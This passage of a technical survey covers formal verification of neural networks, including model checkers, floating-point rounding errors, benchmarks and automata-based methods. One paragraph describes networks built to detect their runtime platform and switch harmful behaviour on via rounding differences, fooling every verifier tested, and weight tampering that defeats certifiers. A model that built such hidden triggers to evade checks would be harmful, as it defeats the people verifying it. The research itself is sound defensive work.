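4. The same holds if the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and moving away, but flying more slowly.

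These properties cover wide ranges of inputs, so testing noise around a single example is not enough to check them. The original FANNet could not check them even with 24 hours of computing. For FANNet+, the researchers first tried a coarse grid of inputs, which took seconds and found no violations. For property 4, the step size was 1,000 units, though the permitted distances span only 300. Finding no violations on such a grid is weak evidence of safety, and property 2 in fact fails on most of the networks.

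Their second method, random input segmentation, divides the range of each input into a few equal segments. It leaves one input free to take any value in its range and fixes each of the other four at a random value from one of its segments. nuXmv then searches for a violation. The program repeats this for every choice of the free input and every combination of the other four inputs' segments. For property 2, the inputs have 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2 segments, so there are 64 + 48 + 48 + 96 + 96 = 352 searches.

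Each search covers one line through a five-dimensional box. Any violation found on a line is real, because the line lies inside the box. But 352 lines leave almost all of the box unexamined, so the method can't prove that a property holds. At best, it can report that it found no counterexample. The paper calls the method sound because its counterexamples are genuine, but "sound" usually means that when a method says a property holds, it does.

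The researchers compared the results with those of Reluplex, an SMT solver with built-in support for ReLUs, and its successor Marabou. With a limit of two hours per property and network, FANNet+ and Reluplex gave these results:

| Property | FANNet+: violated | None found | Timed out | Reluplex: violated | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 21 | 24 |
| 2 | 34 | 0 | 11 | 40 | 2 | 3 |
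| 3 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 3 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 31 | 10 | 3 | 42 | 0 |

FANNet+ is fairly good at finding violations. Marabou also found 34 violations of property 2, though not on exactly the same networks. On three networks, both specialised tools found a violation and FANNet+ timed out. The larger difference is in proofs, where Reluplex produced 107 and FANNet+ produced none. The researchers say they wanted to test whether the results agreed, not to compare speed.

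The results differed only on property 4 for network 2_2. Reluplex and Marabou both proved the property, but FANNet+ returned the counterexample [1600, 3, 0, 1100, 720]. The second number is the angle to the other aircraft, which property 4 requires to be between −0.06 and 0.06. These limits appear to be in radians, since property 3 describes an oncoming aircraft by a heading of at least 3.10, just under half a turn. An angle of 3 radians, about 172 degrees, would put the other aircraft almost directly behind. That aircraft is also slower, so "clear of conflict" would be the right advice.

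If the 3 means degrees, the input is within the limits and both verifiers are wrong. This is possible, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Reluplex* that they therefore can't guarantee soundness. FANNet+ reports that the counterexample was confirmed with Marabou's Python interface. But running the network on this input would confirm only the advice it gives, not that the input meets the conditions of property 4. A mistake with the units seems more likely than two wrong proofs.

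The many timeouts are less surprising given what Katz and colleagues had already found when they tried general-purpose solvers on two ACAS Xu networks. They used eight simple properties, each of which only required finding one suitable input. MathSat, the SMT solver that nuXmv uses, solved two of the eight within four hours each, the faster one in 34 minutes. Two other SMT solvers, Z3 and CVC4, solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. Katz and colleagues attribute the difference to the general solvers' exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. FANNet+ makes each query smaller by fixing most of the inputs, but it still relies on a general solver.

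### Later work with similar tools

No later study seems to have taken nuXmv further on neural networks than FANNet+ did. Researchers have continued to develop specialised verifiers. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

The closest comparison comes from the physics laboratory CERN, where engineers want a neural network to control cooling towers for the Large Hadron Collider. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues checked a preliminary version of this network with three temperature inputs and four hidden layers of eight neurons. They used PLCverif, which translates industrial control programs for a model checker, in this case CBMC. Checking whether the network could select each operating mode took 4,932 seconds on average. The solver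 Z3 took 454 seconds, and the neural network verifier nnenum took less than one second. Temperatures had one decimal place, so there were 273,921 possible inputs, and testing every one against all the properties took 288 seconds.

PLCverif was the slowest method on most of the properties, but it was the only one of the three formal tools that could express all six. The engineers had to split the network in two for nnenum, which accepts only one output, so nnenum could not check properties that involve both the operating mode and the fan speed. One such property required the fan to run at 60% to 100% of full speed in ventilation mode. PLCverif found a violation, and the engineers reproduced this kind of failure in a simulator of the control hardware. Another property compared the selected mode in two successive control cycles, so it involved steps in time, which a single prediction lacks.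 Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif for as many properties as possible and switching to a specialised verifier when it becomes too slow. This is partly because PLCverif checks the program that will run on the controller, with the same data types.

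## Software model checkers on neural network code

At CERN, PLCverif was slow but checked the controller's actual program, whereas a neural network verifier checks a mathematical function. The function uses real numbers, but the program that implements it usually stores each number in 32 bits and rounds after every operation. The program also contains loops, arrays, type conversions and library calls, and a mistake in any of them can matter. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) cites a type conversion error that destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight.

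Software model checkers such as CBMC and ESBMC analyse C code at the level of individual bits, so in principle they can prove properties of a deployed network that a neural network verifier can't.

### Rounding errors

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. Between 8 and 16 the gap, δ, is 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095, and between 16 and 32 it is 2δ.

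This matters for SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use as a cheap replacement for a sigmoid:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

SoftSign always increases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes decreases. Manino and colleagues give a counterexample near 15. SoftSign(15) is exactly 15/16 = 0.9375, but the input three floating-point steps higher, about 15.00000286, gives about 0.93749994.

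The error comes from the addition. The exact value of 1 + x is 16 + 3δ, which lies halfway between the available numbers 16 + 2δ and 16 + 4δ. The usual rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, here 16 + 4δ. The denominator is now too large, and the quotient falls below 15/16. The neighbouring inputs show the same effect in both directions:

| x | 1 + x after rounding | SoftSign(x) |
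|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + δ | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2δ | 16 + 2δ | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3δ | 16 + 4δ | 0.93749994 |
| 15 + 4δ | 16 + 4δ | 0.9375 |

A rounding error of 0.00000006 matters only if it changes the network's answer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such cases with a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. The certifier computes a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. It certifies an image if the winning class leads by enough that no change to the image within a given radius could alter the result. For three image classifiers, Murray found certified inputs that the network, run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, classified differently from a neighbour within the radius. But these radii were at most about 0.000002, and a search over ordinary images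 at commonly used radii found no failures.

Murray then tampered with the weights. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output. In real arithmetic these changes almost cancel, so the certifier's analysis of the network stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, and the rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude. The tampered digit classifier got 98.33% of test images right, down from 98.40%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the normal radius that the network classified differently. For a classifier of small colour photographs, he found such images for 370, or 7.9%, of the certified images.

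Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find inputs that refuted the proofs of two verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the hardware and software they run on. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, so a network can use it to switch harmful behaviour on or off. The order of additions can be used in the same way. The paper's networks misled every verifier tested. The gap between what is proved and what the program computes therefore seems small for honestly trained networks, but it is serious if an untrusted party supplies the weights.

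### From C code to a formula

The tent network from earlier, which computes max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2), shows what a bounded model checker does with such code. A test program lets x be any 32-bit number, assumes that it lies between 0 and 2, computes the output y, and reports an error if y is above 1. The model checker unrolls any loops and gives every computed value its own name. It then joins the assignments, the assumption and the negated property into one formula. With ⊗ and ⊖ for multiplication and subtraction with rounding, the conditions are:

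0 ≤ x ≤ 2
t = (2 ⊗ x) ⊖ 2
h₁ = x if x > 0, otherwise 0
h₂ = t if t > 0, otherwise 0
y = h₁ ⊖ h₂
y > 1

No solution exists, because t is rounded only when it is negative, and h₂ is then 0 anyway. The loops in network code run a fixed number of times, so this is a full proof.

CBMC mainly translates the formula into propositional logic, with a variable for every bit. ESBMC, which began with much of CBMC's code, instead gives an SMT solver a formula that still contains the arithmetic. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, explain that this gives smaller formulas. But the solver usually still has to reduce floating-point operations to bits.

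Floating-point arithmetic is hard for a solver to reason about when it is encoded as a Boolean circuit. To multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers, the circuit forms 24·24 = 576 products of single bits, adds them, shifts the result and rounds it to 24 bits. The weights of a trained network are constants, which simplifies the multiplication but not the rounding. Addition is also awkward, because the circuit must first shift the smaller number to line up the digits, and the size of the shift depends on both values. A neuron with 100 inputs needs about 100 multiplications and 100 additions, and each addition starts from the rounded result of the one before. The solver can't reorder the additions, since a different order can give a different answer. It also can't treat the whole chain as one linear expression, the simplification that makes neural network verifiers fast.

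Early work with ESBMC mostly concerned simpler number formats. *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) covers networks whose numbers have a fixed count of binary digits before and after the point. With two binary digits after the point, for example, 0.3 becomes 0.25. The paper supplies ESBMC with versions of the four arithmetic operations that include rounding and overflow. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) extends this work to quantized networks, which store weights and signals in only a few bits, and *QNNVerifier* (2021) presents the resulting tool.

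### NeuroCodeBench 2.0

The largest test of software verifiers on floating-point networks is NeuroCodeBench. The first version, *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), showed that leading tools could not give correct verdicts on most of its properties. Version 2.0, by Manino and colleagues, contains 912 C programs, 450 safe and 462 unsafe, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Converters designed for microcontrollers produced the network code, so each program fixes one order of operations. A proof about the program may not hold for the same network on a graphics processor.

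The researchers wanted to know the right verdict for each task in advance. For single functions, they ran the code on every possible 32-bit input, about 4.3 billion values. Other tasks, such as the SAT ReLU networks described earlier, have a known answer by construction. For networks taken from VNN-COMP, the researchers confirmed every "unsafe" label by running a counterexample through the C code.

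Some labels are less certain. The 125 "safe" labels on the competition networks rely on verifiers that assume real arithmetic. The argument for the Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a string of signs, assumes that the activation function never decreases. Half of these networks use SoftSign, and rounding could break that assumption, making a few labels wrong if the thresholds are tight enough.

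Manino and colleagues tested eight tools, using the versions and settings their developers submitted to the 2024 software verification competition, SV-COMP. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task.

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
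| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and an incorrect one on 3%, so 22% of all definite verdicts were wrong. The number of correct verdicts is a weak measure by itself, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have been right 462 times, more often than any of the tools.

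Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms and ten were false proofs, all by PeSCo on SAT ReLU networks. False alarms are less dangerous than false proofs, and an engineer can expose them by running the program on the input the tool reports, though Pinaka, unlike CBMC, does not report one.

All the researchers have helped develop ESBMC, the only tool that solved more than 40 tasks without an error. They ran all the tools, including ESBMC, without changes. But they used a version of ESBMC from after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench, which had prompted the ESBMC team to fix many errors on this kind of code. Other teams could also have used that benchmark to improve their tools.

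The experiment also tests methods beyond model checking. According to Dantas and colleagues, CBMC uses bounded model checking and DIVINE uses explicit search, but several of the other tools are hybrids. ESBMC adds k-induction to bounded model checking, trying to prove that if a property holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next step. CPAchecker combines both methods with abstraction, and 2LS combines k-induction with rough bounds on each variable.

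### Size and unsupported code

The results become much worse as the tasks grow from single layers and functions to whole networks. The percentages below are averages over the eight tools:

| Category | Tasks | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with bounded slope | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
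| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks approximating a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning networks | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability density networks | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The single layers have at most ten inputs. Only CBMC solved any of the reinforcement learning tasks, with 80 correct verdicts, and no tool solved a probability density task.

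ESBMC solved only 16 of the 96 SAT ReLU tasks. These were all twelve tasks with five logical variables, whose networks have at most 322 parameters, and four of those with eight variables. Neural network verifiers do far better on the same construction. Manino also proposed the SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, which has up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers solved all 100 of its problems. The weights in these networks are small whole numbers, so rounding should hardly affect the correct result, but a software verifier's formula must still describe rounding at every operation.

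ESBMC solved 6 of 96 tasks on the polynomial networks. Each of these networks has a single input, and trying every value in the training range had already given the right verdicts. Exhaustive testing also did better than the formal tool on the leukemia and cooling-tower networks.

Many failures were unrelated to size. In almost a third of the cases without a verdict, the tool stopped within seconds, often because it did not support some function in the code. For example, CPAchecker stops with an error at `memset`, the standard C function for filling a block of memory, and 2LS rejects many mathematical functions. Better engineering could fix these problems without new theory.

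### Mathematical functions

C programs get functions such as the exponential and the cosine from a standard library, math.h. The C99 standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation, so a verifier has to make its own assumptions about them. CBMC lets most of them return any number, sometimes within a range such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. It can therefore report violations that the real functions would never cause.

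In a second experiment, Manino and colleagues added C code for these functions to the programs, taken from the libraries MUSL and CORE-MATH. With MUSL, CBMC's incorrect verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and its correct ones from 371 to 354. Pinaka's incorrect verdicts fell from 82 to 5, and its correct ones rose from 115 to 123. PeSCo's incorrect verdicts rose from 10 to 45. ESBMC, which already uses parts of MUSL, lost 15 correct verdicts and gained 3 incorrect ones. 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer returned no verdicts.

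The researchers call the improvement minor, which is accurate if the aim is to solve more tasks. Across all eight tools, correct verdicts fell from 793 to 716. But incorrect verdicts fell from 225 to 95, which reduced their share of definite verdicts from 22% to 12%.

### Changes since 2018

To measure progress, the researchers ran each year's version of ESBMC on the same 912 tasks:

| Version | Correct | Incorrect |
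|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The peak in 2022 and 2023 came from a bug in ESBMC's k-induction, which made it declare many programs safe without a valid proof. About half the tasks are safe, so many of these verdicts were correct by chance. The team discovered the bug only after the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. Developers of other tools told the researchers that they had fixed many errors in response to the benchmark before SV-COMP 2024. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined the competition in 2026 and has had a smaller effect so far. Over these years, reliability has improved the most, since the 2026 version of ESBMC solves about as many tasks as the 2018 version but makes no mistakes on them.

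### Errors in neural network verifiers

Neural network verifiers also make mistakes. When Manino and colleagues converted the competition networks to C, they could not reproduce any of the known counterexamples for 2 of the 208 unsafe properties, and removed both tasks. They reproduced at least one counterexample for each of the other 206, so translating these networks to 32-bit code rarely changed the verdict.

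VNN-COMP has had trouble with borderline cases. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, the input had to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers computed the output themselves with fixed software. If the output missed the required values by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers could not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

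Wrong proofs are harder to detect when no one knows of a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small networks to misclassify certain chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Any tool that reports one of these cases as robust must contain an error.

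Three well-known tools have wrongly reported unsafe cases as proved safe. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for all ten unsafe cases, in at least one setting, on two networks with average pooling, which replaces small windows of an image by their averages. Both tools relied on the same library, which wrongly assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap or leave gaps. This was an ordinary programming error, unrelated to rounding, and the library's developers have since fixed it. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the bug, because they agreed. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 cases on three other networks, possibly because of a problem in its use of an external solver.

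VNN-COMP 2026 included a new set of 60 such problems. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only mistake in the regular part of the competition, where it solved 3,164 problems. Excluding one unfinished tool, fewer than 1% of all definite answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. This is lower than the 22% for the software verifiers, but the tasks were different, and a false proof can go unnoticed when the right answer is unknown.

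Specialised tools can also deal with rounding directly. Murray calculates how far rounding could move a network's outputs within the radius, and certifies an image only if the winning class leads by enough to cover this error as well. His program rejects all the false certificates he had found and takes milliseconds per image. It certifies slightly fewer correctly classified images than the real-number version, except on the colour photographs, where the loss is larger. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the program. The method covers fully connected networks and assumes the code implements the network correctly. A software model checker could catch errors that break this assumption, such as a wrong array index or a faulty type conversion, and single layers are small enough for current tools to check at least some of the time.

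## Networks turned into decision diagrams and automata

If model checkers work well on any neural networks, they should work well on binarized and recurrent ones. Binarized networks avoid most of the real-number arithmetic that makes trained networks hard to model check, and recurrent networks run in time steps, which other networks lack.

### Binarized networks as decision diagrams

A binarized network is a chain of blocks. Each neuron in an internal block multiplies its inputs by weights of +1 or −1, adds the results and a bias, and rescales the sum with constants from training. It outputs +1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The last block computes a sum for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Binarized networks suit small devices because they need little memory and use fast operations on single bits.

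The bias and the rescaling constants are real numbers, but they only determine the threshold that the sum has to reach. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses this to turn every neuron into a counting rule. For example, a neuron with weights +1, +1 and −1 might output +1 if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 0. An input adds 1 to the sum if it has the same sign as its weight, and subtracts 1 otherwise. If k of the three inputs agree with their weights, the sum is k − (3 − k) = 2k − 3, which is at least 0 when k is 2 or 3. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least two of x₁ = +1, x₂ = +1 and x₃ = −1 are true.

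A binary decision diagram for this rule tests one input at a time and only has to keep track of the count:

| Node | Input tested | Agreements so far | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | 0 | go to B | go to C |
| B | x₂ | 1 | output +1 | go to D |
| C | x₂ | 0 | go to D | output −1 |
| D | x₃ | 1 | output +1 | output −1 |

Two paths lead to node D because it does not matter which of the first two inputs agreed. This sharing keeps the diagrams small. A neuron with n inputs that needs k agreements takes k(n − k + 1) nodes, so one with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 takes 2,550 nodes, although its inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations.

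The harder part is combining the neurons. The tool, also called BDD4BNN, works block by block. It computes the set of vectors that one block can output and considers only those as inputs to the next, much as a symbolic model checker computes reachable states. It ends with one diagram per class, containing exactly the inputs the network assigns to that class. Counting the inputs in a finished diagram is quick, so the tool can report how many inputs the network misclassifies as well as whether there are any.

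Zhang and colleagues trained twelve networks on handwritten digits shrunk to between 9 and 784 black-or-white pixels, and gave the tool eight hours per problem. Building a diagram that covered every possible image took 28 seconds for a network with 16 pixels and 96 hidden neurons. For a network with 36 pixels and 25 hidden neurons, it took three hours, and the diagram had 153 million nodes. The tool timed out on a network with 64 pixels and only 10 hidden neurons.

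For larger networks, they restricted the inputs to images that differ from a given test image in at most r pixels. These are average times over ten test images for four of the networks:

| Pixels | Hidden neurons | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 109 s | 2,293 s | 17,811 s (5 failed) |
| 100 | 100 | 653 s | 17,399 s (1 failed) | all failed |
| 784 | 180 | 7 s | 12 s | 238 s |
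| 784 | 200 | 17 s | 403 s | 11,058 s (1 failed) |

Across eight networks, the tool finished all 80 problems with r = 4, 75 with r = 5 and 48 with r = 6. Layer width seems to matter more than the number of pixels. The faster of the two 784-pixel networks has 30 neurons in its first layer, while the slower 100-pixel network has 100.

On the 100-pixel networks, the diagrams are hard to justify for r = 4, because only 4,087,976 images lie within four pixels of a given one, and an ordinary program that processes 64 signals at once could test them all in seconds. On the 784-pixel networks, about 320 trillion images lie within six pixels of a given one. Testing them all would take far too long, but the tool took four minutes on average for the faster network.

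That network classifies 88% of test images correctly. For eight of the ten test images, the tool proved that changing up to six pixels never leads to a wrong answer. Each proof took between 30 seconds and about three hours. Of the other two images, the network misclassified one even without changes, and changing a single pixel was enough to make it misclassify the other. For r = 2, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% misclassified images. All of these errors come from the same two images, so the average does not mean that the network is moderately fragile everywhere.

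BDD4BNN, which translates the network directly, was also faster than an earlier method that learned the diagram by querying the network. With r = 6, the earlier method took 403 seconds on a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, while BDD4BNN took about three seconds on one with ten hidden neurons.

### A temporal logic for blocks

*An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BLTL, a temporal logic for binarized networks. As in ReLU Temporal Logic, time means depth, and each step applies one block. The term ▷²u is the vector that u becomes after two blocks, so in a network with two blocks the formula ▷²u = ▷²v means that the inputs u and v lead to the same output. Local robustness around u is a conjunction of such equations, one for each nearby v.

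Each formula is translated into a finite automaton that reads a network as a word whose letters are the blocks f₀, f₁ and so on. For ▷²u = ▷²v, the automaton starts with the pair (u, v). After reading f₀ it holds the pair (f₀(u), f₀(v)), and after f₁ it holds the two outputs and accepts if they are equal. The number of states can grow exponentially with the formula's length, so the program constructs only the parts of the automaton it needs.

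Tao and colleagues use BLTL to design networks, although it could also verify trained ones. They treat the blocks as unknowns and use an SMT solver to find some input-output pairs for each block that together satisfy the formula. They then train the blocks to reproduce these pairs and retrain the whole network on ordinary data. Because retraining can undo the property, they give test results for the finished network but no proof that the property holds.

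In one experiment, networks predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The formula required the same answer when only the person's sex or race changed. The share of test cases that met this requirement rose from 89–96% to 98–100%, but accuracy fell from 78–80% to 74–76%. About three quarters of the people in this data set earn $50,000 or less, so a network that always gave that answer would meet the requirement in every case and be about 75% accurate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from networks that ignore most of their input.

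### Learning an automaton from a recurrent network

A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers as its memory. For each symbol it reads, it computes a new memory from the symbol and the old memory, and after the last symbol it accepts or rejects the sequence. It is therefore a transition system that takes one step per symbol, and its runs can be any length. But its states are vectors of real numbers, so a model checker cannot list them.

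One solution is to learn a finite automaton that behaves like the network. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, some of them accepting, and a fixed next state for each combination of state and input symbol. The standard learning method is Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one sequence. An equivalence query compares the current automaton with the network and returns a sequence on which they differ, if there is one.

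L* relies on the fact that two prefixes can share a state if every continuation gives the same result for both. It keeps a table with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns, and turns each distinct row into a state.

Suppose a network accepts the sequences of a's and b's that never contain two a's in a row. L* first tries the empty sequence, a and b. The network accepts all three, so the first automaton has a single state and accepts everything. An equivalence query might then return aa, which the network rejects. L* adds a and aa as beginnings and notices a conflict. The empty sequence and a had looked the same, but one more a leads to acceptance after the empty sequence and to rejection after a. It therefore adds "another a" as a column:

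| Beginning | Accepted as it is | Accepted after another a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes |
| a | yes | no |
| aa | no | no |

Every other beginning that L* tries, such as b, ab or aab, has one of these three rows. The resulting automaton has three states and matches the network exactly.

Checking the learned automaton is easy. If the specification is also an automaton, the model checker runs the two side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states in which the learned automaton accepts and the specification rejects. If each automaton has 30 states, there are at most 900 pairs.

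Equivalence queries are the difficult part, because nobody can compare a network with an automaton on infinitely many sequences. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, replace each equivalence query with a model check followed by a random test. Suppose the specification forbids the network to accept any sequence containing aaa. The one-state automaton accepts aaa, so the model checker reports it, and the program runs the network on it. The network rejects aaa, so the mistake is in the automaton, and L* can use aaa to correct it. If the network had accepted aaa, this would have been a real violation and the program would have stopped.

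Once the automaton passes the model check, the program draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If the program finds one, L* continues with that sequence. Otherwise the program reports that the property holds.

### Experiments with learned automata

To test this method, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five symbols. They trained a recurrent network to imitate each one, using the common LSTM design. They also made 138 specifications by relaxing the original automata, so that a perfectly trained network would have met all of them. Each method had ten minutes per specification:

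| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average counterexample length | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing only | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Learn an automaton, then check it | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Combined method | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most violations, but the combined method was more than four times as fast and its counterexamples were a tenth as long, which makes them easier to understand. Checking only after learning a complete automaton worked poorly. The automata learned this way had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the combined method, and much of the extra size probably described errors unrelated to the specification.

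The automaton can also show that a counterexample is part of a pattern. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and in the learned automaton the symbols abce formed a loop. The researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting sequence. They found such loops for 81 of the 109 violations.

In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca use a version of L* to learn only the errors, the sequences that the network accepts and the property forbids, without a separate model checker. For each membership query, the program runs the network, tests the sequence against the property and combines the two results. The property can therefore be anything that a program can test on one sequence at a time, including a second network or rules about matching brackets that no finite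 automaton can express.

Most of their networks were very small, with a three-dimensional LSTM layer. One imitated a cruise controller. An automaton learned from it in the usual way violated a requirement, but the network did not reproduce the counterexample, so the violation came from the automaton's imperfect approximation of the network. Another network learned the behaviour of an online shop from data in which the researchers had planted forbidden sequences to show that their method could find them.

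### What an approximate automaton can prove

In both methods, a reported violation is certain, because the program has checked that the network itself accepts a forbidden sequence. A positive verdict is only statistical. It means that, with confidence 1 − γ, the probability that the network accepts a random sequence and the specification forbids it is below ε.

If that probability were ε or more, m random sequences would all miss the violations with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both ε and γ to 0.0005, for which about 15,200 sequences are enough. The program may test many automata, and each test is another chance for a wrong one to pass, so it starts with about 16,600 sequences and adds about 1,400 in every later round.

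The guarantee depends on how the program draws its sequences. In these experiments, by default, each of the five symbols was equally likely and the sequence stopped with a fixed probability at each step. The sequence abcee therefore has a probability below (1/5)⁵ = 0.00032, and the longer sequences from its loop add almost nothing to the total. A network that failed on all of these sequences and no others could still pass with ε = 0.0005. The sequences that matter in practice may also be much more common, or much rarer, than in the random sample.

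Model checking the automaton makes the search for violations faster and its results clearer, but a positive verdict is still statistical rather than a proof, and no stronger than random testing alone would give. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove the same guarantee for random testing alone as for their combined method. In the method of Mayr and colleagues, every query to a network with no errors returns "no", so the first automaton is empty and the verdict depends only on the random test.

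L* may also never finish, because some recurrent networks recognise languages that no finite automaton can. Mayr and colleagues therefore limit the number of states. Large alphabets are also a problem, because L* tests every symbol after each prefix it has made into a state. This takes few queries with five symbols, but each new state would require tens of thousands with the vocabulary of a language model.

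Other researchers analyse the network's memory directly. Unrolling a recurrent network for a fixed number of steps gives a feedforward network whose size grows with the number of steps. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids this growth by searching for invariants, statements that remain true from one step to the next. Suppose the memory h starts at 0 and changes to max(0, ½h + x), where the input x lies between 0 and 1. If h is at most 2 before a step, it is at most ½·2 + 1 = 2 afterwards. A neural network verifier can check this single step, and the bound then holds for sequences of any length.

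*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) instead encloses the possible values in polyhedra, and its tool can certify that a network still recognises the spoken word "stop" when noise is added. The errors of such enclosures accumulate over time, and Lin and Hong's *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) reduces them by splitting cases only at the time steps that contribute most to the result. Like the verifiers for feedforward networks, these tools are meant to produce proofs that cover every input in a region, which the learned automata cannot provide.

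### Exact automata for ReLU networks

*Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) shows how to translate any ReLU network with rational weights into an automaton that captures its behaviour exactly on all real inputs. The automaton reads the digits of a number as symbols, so its steps do not correspond to time or layers.

The method writes each input and output in binary, one above the other, with the binary points aligned. The automaton reads one column of digits at a time from left to right and accepts if the numbers are related in the right way. To check that y = 2x, for example, it only needs to confirm that each digit of y equals the next digit of x:

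| Place value | 1 | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Remembering one bit is enough for this. Checking that y = max(0, x) is just as simple. The two rows must match if x has a plus sign, and y must be all zeros if x has a minus sign. The full construction also allows for numbers that can be written in two ways, such as 1.000… and 0.111…. Since real numbers can have infinitely many digits, the construction uses Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences and accept if they visit an accepting state infinitely often.

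Further automata handle addition and multiplication by a fixed weight. Combining them gives an automaton for each neuron, then for each layer, and then for the whole network. To verify a property, the program combines the network's automaton with one for the permitted inputs and another for the forbidden outputs. If the resulting automaton accepts nothing, no permitted input leads to a forbidden output. This proves the property for all real numbers, and checking whether the automaton accepts anything takes time proportional to its number of states.

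The main problem is the number of states, which can multiply each time automata are combined. Sälzer and colleagues prove an upper bound of 2^O(‖N‖) states, where ‖N‖ is roughly the number of bits needed to write down all the weights and biases. Even at one bit per parameter, the exponent for an ACAS Xu network would be in the thousands. A better translation could not avoid exponential growth in general unless P = NP, because quickly producing a small automaton for every network would solve the NP-complete verification problem in polynomial time.

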